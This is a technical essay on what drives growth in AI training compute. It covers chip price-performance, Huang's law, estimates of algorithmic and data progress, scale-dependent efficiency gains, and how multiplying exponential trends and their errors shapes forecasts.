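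Nvidia's Blackwell generation followed the H100. Its first main product, the GB200, offered about 1.75 times the H100's performance per dollar, and the GB300 about 2.3 times. Blackwell's share of AI chip spending rose from about a fifth in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly four fifths a year later. Average performance per dollar grew by 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

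The rate depends a good deal on where the series starts and ends. The series covers only one major change of generation, and its first and last values alone imply growth by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

In constant dollars, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2016, and has about 200 times the performance. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold over roughly nine years, or by a factor of 1.49 a year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run rate, a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is a factor of 1.32 a year. Moore's two-year doubling, a factor of 1.41 a year, falls between the two. Hardware price-performance is thus the part of AI's compute growth that most resembles Moore's Law, in both pace and kind.

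Price-performance also depends on who is buying. Google designs its own chips and pays the manufacturing cost plus the manufacturer's margin, so it avoids Nvidia's high margin. Epoch AI estimates that one of these chips, the TPU v6e, delivers about 2.5 times the average performance per dollar. The comparison favors Google because it sets Google's costs against other companies' selling prices, but the saving is real for Google. A company can therefore get more operations per dollar without any advance in chip technology, and a shortage that raises prices can leave it with fewer.

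### Huang's law

Nvidia's own figures show much faster progress. In 2018 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a company conference that its chips had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes him comparing this with a tenfold gain from Moore's Law, which corresponds to the popular version of the law, a doubling every 18 months. IEEE Spectrum named the faster trend Huang's law.

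*Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post by Merritt, reports that the speed at which a single chip runs AI models rose 1,000-fold in ten years, a doubling every year. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, split the gain into factors and extended the comparison to Blackwell in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026).

| Source of the gain | Ten years to the H100 | Twelve years to Blackwell |
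|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| More work per instruction | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Two pieces of silicon counted as one chip | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Smaller transistors, the subject of Moore's Law, contributed a factor of only 3 to the 5,000-fold gain. The largest contribution came from using fewer bits for each number. Graphics typically uses 32 bits, which gives about seven decimal digits, and scientific computing often uses 64, but neural networks work with much less precision. Nvidia's chips went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Halving the number of bits cuts the energy for a multiplication to about a quarter, because multiplying two numbers means combining every bit of one with every bit of the other.

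The gain from instructions came from reducing overhead. On an older design, fetching and decoding an instruction took about 20 times as much energy as the single calculation it specified. Nvidia introduced instructions that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which spreads that energy over many calculations. Neural networks also contain many zeros, and newer chips can skip some of the multiplications that involve them.

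Most of these gains don't count, or count for less, in the usual measures of price-performance. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit arithmetic for every chip, so a faster 8-bit mode makes no difference. Epoch AI's measure multiplies speed by the number of bits, so doubling the speed by halving the bits leaves the result unchanged. Huang's law, by contrast, is about speed per chip, regardless of price, so joining two pieces of silicon and calling them one chip doubles the result even if the buyer pays twice as much.

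These choices greatly affect the estimate of progress over roughly the same nine years. Dally's figures imply that speed per chip rose about 1,000-fold from the P100's generation to Blackwell. Epoch AI's bit-based measure gives a rise of about 200-fold from the P100 to the GB300, or 37-fold after dividing by the rise in price.

Shorter number formats make training cheaper when developers can use them. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, one from 2017 and one from 2020. At 32 bits, the newer chip offered only 5 per cent more speed per dollar. With shorter formats, Nvidia's newest processors at the time could train models two to three times faster than those of 2017. A measure that fixes the format at 32 bits misses most of that gain.

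Huang's law has less room to continue than the totals suggest. Shorter number formats and lower instruction overhead together supplied a factor of about 400 out of the 5,000, and neither can add much more. Chips have moved to 8-bit and 4-bit formats since 2022, when Lohn and Musser thought shorter formats were already close to their practical limits. But numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits, and Epoch AI sees little or no room left. Instruction overhead is down to about 11 per cent, so removing it completely would add only about a tenth to efficiency. Dally still expects improvements from better number representations, skipping more zeros, and better memory and communication circuits, but these would be new inventions rather than extensions of the earlier methods.

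### OpenAI's "AI and Compute" and the forecasts that followed

OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, estimated the number of operations used to train well-known AI systems, aiming to be right within a factor of two or three. Training compute rose 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year.

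A later addition extended the series back to 1959. Until 2012, the compute used to train AI systems had doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's Law. So for half a century, AI researchers had mostly relied on better hardware for extra compute. OpenAI attributed the faster growth after 2012 partly to specialised chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Typical large projects used one to eight chips in 2012–2014 and ten to a hundred in 2014–2016.

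OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, although cost would eventually limit it. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated when that would happen, assuming that the largest experiment cost about $10 million and that computing would get ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. Since compute was growing tenfold in less than a year, cheaper hardware could account for only a small part of the growth. The largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about the research budget of Amazon or Google, in roughly four years, and $200 billion, or 1 per cent of the US economy, in five or six. A further thousandfold fall in hardware costs would extend the trend by only three or four years.

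Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more optimistic, telling a US House committee that he expected the trend to last five more years with existing hardware.

Lohn and Musser, whose report shares OpenAI's title, repeated the exercise in January 2022. If the price of computing stayed constant, by June 2026 a model on the 3.4-month trend line would cost more than annual US GDP. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years and might have broken already.

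Lohn and Musser believed that OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend had held up to GPT-3, but by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend predicted for its release date. For the end of 2021, the trend predicted about 9×10^25 operations. The largest model of that year in Epoch AI's list, Google's FLAN 137B, used about 2×10^24, and no model on the list reached the predicted figure until Grok 3 in February 2025. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, had already argued that the trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. In the nearly three years since, the compute of the largest experiments had less than doubled, while the trend predicted about ten doublings.

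The 3.4-month rate may also have been too fast for the years it covered. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master from its trend for the largest models because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI's current tables also list AlphaGo Zero at 6.5×10^20 operations, about 1/250 of OpenAI's estimate. The two estimates may differ in how much of the game simulation they include. With the lower figure, compute rose about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling roughly every six months, which is close to the rate since then.

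Epoch AI finds that training compute for notable models of all kinds has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. For the very largest models, growth probably slowed for a while around 2020, as CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* also suggests, and then sped up again. The sceptics' reasoning about cost was sound, and they were right that OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling couldn't last, but compute still grew faster than hardware improved. Compute for leading language models now doubles every 5.2 months because companies were willing to raise spending 3.5-fold a year. OpenAI's trend would have required them to raise it eightfold or more.

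### What a fixed budget buys

Under Moore's Law, a buyer with a fixed budget got more computing every year just by waiting. Chipmakers had to spend more to keep this going, but their research effort grew by only about 7 per cent a year. Training costs for leading AI models have been rising by 250 per cent a year, and the developers, who are the buyers here, pay them directly.

In a response for AI Impacts to OpenAI's analysis of training compute, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that people usually see a rapid rise in a scientific field's spending and other inputs as a bad sign for future research progress. If AI's achievements since 2012 took a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each further advance may be expensive too. Fast growth in compute is therefore weaker evidence of technical progress than an equally fast fall in the price of computing. The argument doesn't show that progress will slow,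 since larger budgets may pay for themselves.

Grok 4 used 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3. If xAI had spent just GPT-3's $2 million in 2025, at the same number of operations per dollar as Grok 4, it could have trained a model with about 6.5 times GPT-3's compute.

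## How better algorithms and data count as extra compute

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier. But it does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026. Since the two models used similar amounts of compute, the improvement came from better methods and training data rather than cheaper chips or bigger budgets.

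Researchers define algorithmic progress, or software progress, as the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It is harder to measure than spending or chip performance because nobody can count it directly.

### Effective compute

Suppose a developer trains a series of ever larger models with the same methods and the same kind of data. On a chart of performance against training compute, the models trace a rising curve. A better method lets the developer reach each level of performance with less compute, which moves the curve to the left. If a third of the compute is now enough, the efficiency gain is 3. Multiplying this gain by the physical compute gives effective compute:

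effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

For example, suppose a model is trained with 10^25 operations using methods three times as efficient as those of the base year. Its effective compute is 3×10^25 operations, which is how many a developer would need to match it using base-year methods.

This assumes that the gain is the same at every scale, so that the old and new curves run parallel. It also refers to a training run that usually never happened, since nobody in 2012 trained a model with the compute of 2025. Researchers instead infer the efficiency gain from the improvement that remains after accounting for compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs doesn't explain. Any error in measuring compute or performance also ends up in the estimated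 gain.

The remaining efficiency gains can also overlap with hardware gains. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving by a factor of about 4 a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suspects that some of this is double counting. For instance, when a developer adapts its training to a new chip's shorter number format, the saving already appears as more operations per dollar. Counting it as algorithmic progress too, and then multiplying the two trends, counts it twice.

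### Tracking the least compute for a fixed score

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a score and measure how fast the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. That is a factor of 1.7 a year, or a halving every 15 months, somewhat faster than Moore's two-year doubling.

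The result depends heavily on the target score. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. At 60 per cent accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months. At 88 per cent, near the best models of the time, it halved every 20 days, which would amount to a 250,000-fold improvement in a year. Few models reach the highest scores, so the rates estimated there are very uncertain.

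The same problem affects the highest estimate for language models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher also posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that combines their results on several benchmarks, or standard tests. It tracked the least training compute that any model had needed so far to reach each level of the index. The median rate of decline across levels was 16-fold a year, an average using Scher's own weights was about 60-fold, and one level gave 30,000-fold. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

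These figures measure how quickly later developers catch up to a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers know the goal is possible and can train on the output of existing models. The measured speed also depends on how efficient the first model was. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. More likely, xAI used more compute for Grok 4 than it needed.

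### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative uses every model in a data set, whatever its score, and fits an equation that relates performance to compute and date. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting text, where lower is better. Their equation has the form

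loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the network, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The factors q_N and q_D represent how efficiently developers use parameters and data, and the equation makes both grow exponentially with the calendar date. In effect, the fit attributes to the date any improvement that larger models and more data don't explain.

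By this method, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3, and it compounds to about 22,000-fold in a decade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the same approach gave a halving every 9 months for image recognition, with an interval of 4 to 25 months.

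Loss on old collections of text is a poor guide to what recent models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is what extra compute adds and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k separately, they needed models of different sizes built to the same recipe, and found enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. These gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6-fold, each year.

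The estimate depends almost entirely on k, because if compute adds little capability, algorithms must have contributed more of the observed improvement. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives algorithmic progress of 4-fold a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 20-fold. With statistical error, the range is 1- to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues also say they assumed the gain was the same at all scales because they lacked the data to test this.

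Anson Ho, who led both papers, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The 2024 estimate covered only pre-training, the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It left out post-training, which later teaches the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. By one estimate, the first reasoning models gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. But developers publish little about the compute they use in post-training, so nobody has measured its trend properly.

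Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, based on the 2024 work, and Eli Lifland's *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* gives 6.3. Gundlach and colleagues estimate in *The Price of Progress* that better algorithms also cut the cost of running trained models about 3-fold a year.

### Better labs may need less compute

In the 2024 equation, every developer has the same efficiency in a given year, so a university group and the best company lab differ only in how much compute and data they use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could badly distort the results, because developers choose how much to spend after they see how good their methods are.

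The bias could go either way. A lab with better methods might release the leading model without a huge data set. Large data sets would then tend to belong to labs with weaker methods, so the fit would underestimate the effect of extra data and overestimate algorithmic progress. But the labs with the most data may also have the best methods. In that case, the fit would attribute gains from better algorithms to data, and algorithmic progress would look too slow.

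The 2024 equation calculates progress in data efficiency by dividing one fitted number, which describes how fast loss falls over time, by another, β, which describes how fast loss falls with more data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 fit put it at about 0.04. If selection bias explains the whole gap, the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold, and the halving time is six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two values of β may differ for other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

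Whitfill also simulated data with true progress of 45 per cent a year. The fitted estimate was only 16.5 per cent when the correlation between the quality of a lab's methods and the size of its data set was 0.5, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much labs differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Labs do seem to differ a good deal. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tracks the smallest models that reach a given benchmark score, and finds that company-specific progress contributed about as much to their efficiency as progress shared across the field. So the assumption of equal quality is wrong, though this doesn't show which way the bias runs. But a ninefold correction seems hard to reconcile with direct comparisons of models. For example, Ho's comparison of gpt-oss-20b with earlier GPT models implies progress of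 2- to 5-fold a year.

### Rebuilding the old methods

Historical data can't show how a 2012 method would have performed with 2023 compute, but researchers can at least test old methods at small scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained networks with older and newer methods on the same text and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss.

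The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time to see what it contributes. The changes they tested included different ways to represent word order, rescale values between layers, and adjust the network's parameters. They also tested the switch to the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

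Gundlach and colleagues had to rely on published estimates for three other changes. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 2, better data by up to 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Including these changes brings the total gain to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

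To see whether scale could explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading language networks before transformers appeared in 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers. For each design, the loss above the minimum followed a power law in compute, meaning that multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplied this loss by another fixed factor. The exponent was −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs.

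Because the exponents differ, the curves are not parallel. If a transformer trained with compute T and an LSTM reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute must be proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or T^1.39. Dividing by T gives

gain from using a transformer ∝ T^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. At 10^15 operations, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match it, and at about 3×10^16 it needed 29 times as much. (An earlier version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26.) The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its efficiency gain grows with compute. By contrast, the changes researchers made to the transformer after 2017 hardly affected the exponent, which was 0.089 in a version without them.

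The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. A training run's compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. Until 2022, many developers may have followed a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study then found that both should grow by about 3.2 times. The two rules give similar results at around 10^20 operations, but the difference widens beyond that.

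Extending the fitted curves to 1.3×10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total gain is within a factor of 6.5 of the 2024 estimate. Most of it comes from two changes whose benefits depend on scale, rather than from a steady flow of new ideas. A developer limited to 10^16 operations may see a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's Law gives in ten years.

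The weakness of this result is how far it extrapolates. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the calculation extends a straight line across more than five orders of magnitude. The earlier version extrapolated further, to 10^23 operations, where the gain exceeded 20,000-fold. In the abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a gain of 6,930-fold for 2012 to 2023, about twice their current figure. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent, with the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, gives totals from 485 to about 36,000.

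The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years finding the best settings for large transformers and few have done the same for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM curve might be steeper and the transformer's advantage smaller. The experiments show convincingly that the advantage grows over the range tested, but the size of the gain at 2023 scale is still very uncertain.

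### The case for better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, are fairly similar in design. They came out nearly six years apart, and at Ho's rate of 10-fold a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in that time. One possible explanation for such a large gain between similar designs is that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Another is that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data.

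In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that the Chinese model Qwen3 performs far better than Llama 2 despite having practically the same design and training set-up. He attributes the difference to their training data. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from large amounts of mathematics, code and questions that other models had generated to teach the skills benchmarks measure. Developers also pay experts to write examples. Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

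Millidge offered this view from experience and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel and Han published a version of that experiment in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public model recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models using ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than loss, because loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text.

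At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12 by 3.7 because, as in the ablations, separate gains don't simply multiply when combined.

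Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for larger models. A small network has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large one can absorb nearly everything, so strict filtering may leave it too little to learn from. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites other research in which filtering helped at small scale but did harm with enough compute. Conversely, the experiment might understate the value of new model designs, since many of them exist to keep very large training runs stable and affordable. It also left out synthetic data and writing by paid experts.

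A competition to train a small language model as fast as possible gives a rough check. Contestants must reach a fixed loss on fixed data with a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach uses the competition's records and the original GPT-2 to estimate that methods alone improved efficiency 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Including better data and better use of it raises the estimate to about 2.2-fold a year.

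Gundlach attributes much of that extra gain to how developers use their data. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and using more text would have been more efficient. He estimates the effect of data quality, for a fixed amount of text, at 2- to 4-fold over the whole period. He finds Millidge's argument more persuasive for specialised benchmarks such as advanced mathematics, where developers can produce data aimed at the test.

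Training a model to match GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in 2026, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes roughly divides this fall into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for running the hardware more efficiently and 8 for better data. He chose these guesses to fit the total, but they show that no single factor has to explain the whole fall.

Some gains from better data also depend on compute that the estimates leave out. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained the teacher. Distillation therefore makes catching up with the best models look very efficient, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone build a better one.

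Data and scale-dependence probably both matter, as Ho concludes. He notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. Better data may also change the slope of the curve, in which case the two explanations overlap.

### The part of the trend that needs growing compute

Scale-dependence changes what a measured rate of algorithmic progress means. The usual calculation treats capability as efficiency times compute, A × T, and finds A by dividing capability by T. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* contrasts this with a deliberately extreme alternative:

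capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A stays at 1,000 while compute T rises from 1 to 10. Capability then rises from 1 to 100. Apparent efficiency, which is capability divided by compute, rises from 1 to 10 even though nobody has improved an algorithm. This apparent efficiency gain stops if compute stops growing.

Gundlach and colleagues find the same effect in their reconstruction. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that differ only in size, with compute growing at the historical rate. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of these models rises by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, it stays at a constant factor of 2 and shows no progress at all. (Even this factor may grow with scale. Forethought cites two studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold from mixture-of-experts designs in larger training runs.)

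Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks that AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. If they compare new methods with recent ones at current scale, scale-dependence would inflate their figures only slightly. Public estimates cover many years, so scale-dependence could inflate them more.

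The estimated gain from better algorithms is much smaller when compute is held fixed. Forethought uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, in which the gain was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it did historically but only 155-fold for a model limited to 10^18 operations. Spread over 2017 to 2025, these gains amount to doublings every 7 and 13 months, respectively. Gundlach and colleagues spread the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 instead, which gives a doubling every 18 months. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, the switch to the transformer.

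The table compares the main estimates.

| Source | What it measures | Factor a year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a fixed capability score | 6 (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up to a fixed benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10 (2 to 50) |
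| Gundlach and colleagues | Rebuilt methods, compute growing, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach | Rebuilt methods at 10^18 operations, 2012–2023 | 1.58 |
| Gundlach | Small-model competition, fixed data | 1.6 |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data at 10^19 operations, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |

The experiments at fixed, small scales all give about 1.6-fold a year, not much more than the 1.41-fold of Moore's Law. Their agreement is partly a coincidence, since they include different things. Scale also doesn't explain the whole difference from the higher estimates, because the experiments leave out post-training and most synthetic data, which probably account for much of the recent improvement in benchmark scores.

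If compute had stopped growing, algorithms might still have improved faster than these slower rates. Researchers looked for methods that worked well at large scale because they expected to have more compute. With a fixed supply, they might have put more effort into methods that suit small models, and nobody knows how much progress they would have made. This uncertainty matters for forecasts in which AI systems speed up AI research, because those forecasts often assume that algorithms can improve quickly without larger training runs.

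Still, part of the measured exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency exists only because compute grew. Better hardware price-performance helps every buyer, whatever the size of the training run, but the transformer's advantage depends on scale. It gave someone with 10^15 operations an eightfold gain over an LSTM, and that gain became hundreds of times as large only for developers who could pay for runs millions of times larger.

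## What multiplying several exponential trends does to a forecast

Effective compute combines the three trends behind AI progress:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × efficiency gain

Forecasters often extend the product of the three trends as a single straight line on a logarithmic chart. Small differences in the assumed rates lead to very large differences in the forecast within a few years, and multiplying the trends is valid only if they are separate.

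### Adding the growth rates

Suppose the three factors grow at constant continuous rates a, b and c. After t years, their product has grown by

exp(at) × exp(bt) × exp(ct) = exp((a + b + c)t)

The product of exponentials is therefore another exponential, and its rate is the sum of the separate rates. For yearly factors, this means multiplying. For doubling times, the reciprocals add:

1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃

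In November 2026, training costs for leading language models were growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and the performance per dollar of AI chips by 1.49. For algorithms and data, Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* gives a factor of 3. Multiplying them gives

3.5 × 1.49 × 3 = 15.6

or a doubling every three months. The natural logarithms of the three factors are 1.25, 0.40 and 1.10, which add up to 2.75. Spending therefore supplies about 46 per cent of the growth, hardware 14 per cent and algorithms 40 per cent. If only hardware improved, effective compute would double every 21 months.

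A steady combined growth rate doesn't show how fast each factor is growing. Someone who saw only growth by a factor of 15.6 a year could explain it just as well by better algorithms alone, with no extra compute. The combined rate would also stay the same if annual spending growth fell from a factor of 3.5 to 2 while algorithmic progress sped up from a factor of 3 to 5.25.

When exponential trends are multiplied, each keeps its share of the growth for as long as the rates last, so even the slowest never becomes negligible. If the trends were added instead, the fastest-growing one would soon dwarf the others, and the total would curve upward on a logarithmic chart until it did.

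The algorithm rate is by far the least certain of the three. The table holds the spending and hardware rates fixed and uses three values for the algorithm rate: Anson Ho's best guess of 10, and 2 and 50, the ends of his 80 per cent interval.

| Algorithms, factor a year | Effective compute, factor a year | Doubling time | Algorithms' share of growth | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4 | 3.5 months | 30% | 120,000-fold |
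| 3 | 15.6 | 3.0 months | 40% | 940,000-fold |
| 10 | 52 | 2.1 months | 58% | 390 million-fold |
| 50 | 261 | 1.5 months | 70% | 1.2 trillion-fold |

Shortening the doubling time from 3.5 months to 1.5 months makes the result after five years about ten million times larger. Spending contributes most to growth if algorithms improve 2- or 3-fold a year, but algorithms contribute most if they improve 10-fold.

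### How errors combine

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so errors in the logarithms add up as well. If the errors are independent, some usually offset others. Their typical combined size is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

where each σ is the typical error in the logarithm of one yearly factor. Suppose all three factors are typically off by 1.3 times in either direction. The product is then off by 1.3^√3, or about 1.6 times. If the errors always go the same way, nothing cancels and the product is off by 1.3³, or 2.2 times.

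Errors in a growth rate also compound. Overestimating the growth factor by 1.6 times every year makes a ten-year forecast roughly 100 times too high, and overestimating it by 2.2 times makes the forecast about 2,600 times too high. Errors that vary randomly from year to year add up to much less. Ten independent yearly errors of 1.3 times typically combine to a factor of 2.3, whereas the same error repeated every year gives 13.8.

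An error in the starting level doesn't compound. If today's effective compute is a tenth of what a forecaster thinks, the forecast for 2036 is still ten times too high. If effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year, it reaches the forecast level only ten months late.

Many forecasts ask when effective compute will reach some threshold. If the threshold is R times the present level,

years = log R / (a + b + c)

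The time a forecast gives is inversely proportional to the total continuous growth rate, so overestimating that rate causes a larger error than underestimating it by the same amount. At 15.6-fold growth a year, a millionfold increase takes five years. If the continuous rate is actually 50% lower, it takes ten years, and if the rate is 50% higher, it takes 3.3.

Most of the uncertainty in the combined growth rate comes from algorithms. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for growth in physical compute is a factor of 4 to 6 a year, much narrower than Ho's 2 to 50 for algorithms. The central values, 5 and 10, multiply to 50. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the 80 per cent interval for the product is about 10 to 250. Uncertainty about algorithms alone would give almost exactly the same interval, so better data on chips and budgets would hardly narrow it.

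The errors are probably correlated. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for example, models algorithmic progress as the result of experiments that need compute. If that is right, a forecaster who overestimates future compute will overestimate algorithmic progress too.

Some errors in the individual trends cancel when the trends are multiplied. Researchers infer algorithmic progress from the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so if they overestimate the growth in compute, they underestimate algorithmic progress by the same factor, and their estimate of the product, effective compute, is still right. They can therefore know past growth in effective compute more accurately than how much each trend contributed. But a forecast requires separate estimates, because spending and algorithms have different limits.

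### Counting the same gain twice

The simplest kind of double counting comes from unclear definitions. Training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. A forecaster might treat this as a further trend and multiply:

3.5 × 1.49 × 1.4 = 7.3

Multiplying growth in spending by growth in run length overstates the growth of training compute, which was measured at about a factor of 5 a year. The cost of a training run already reflects its length, so the calculation counts length twice. If "spending" meant the purchase price of the computers, run length would be a separate factor, since the same computers do twice the work in twice the time.

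A subtler kind arises when researchers measure one trend while another is moving. With scale-dependent improvements such as the transformer, measured efficiency rises partly because compute rises. A simple way to write this is

efficiency = exp(ct) × compute^s

where c is the rate of progress at a fixed scale and s describes how strongly the gain depends on scale. For the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, small experiments gave an s of 0.39.

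Suppose compute grows 5-fold a year and measured efficiency grows 3-fold. If s is 0.39, the growth in compute alone raises efficiency by a factor of 5^0.39, or about 1.9. The remaining factor of 1.6 comes from progress at a fixed scale. The combined growth of 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year still describes the past correctly.

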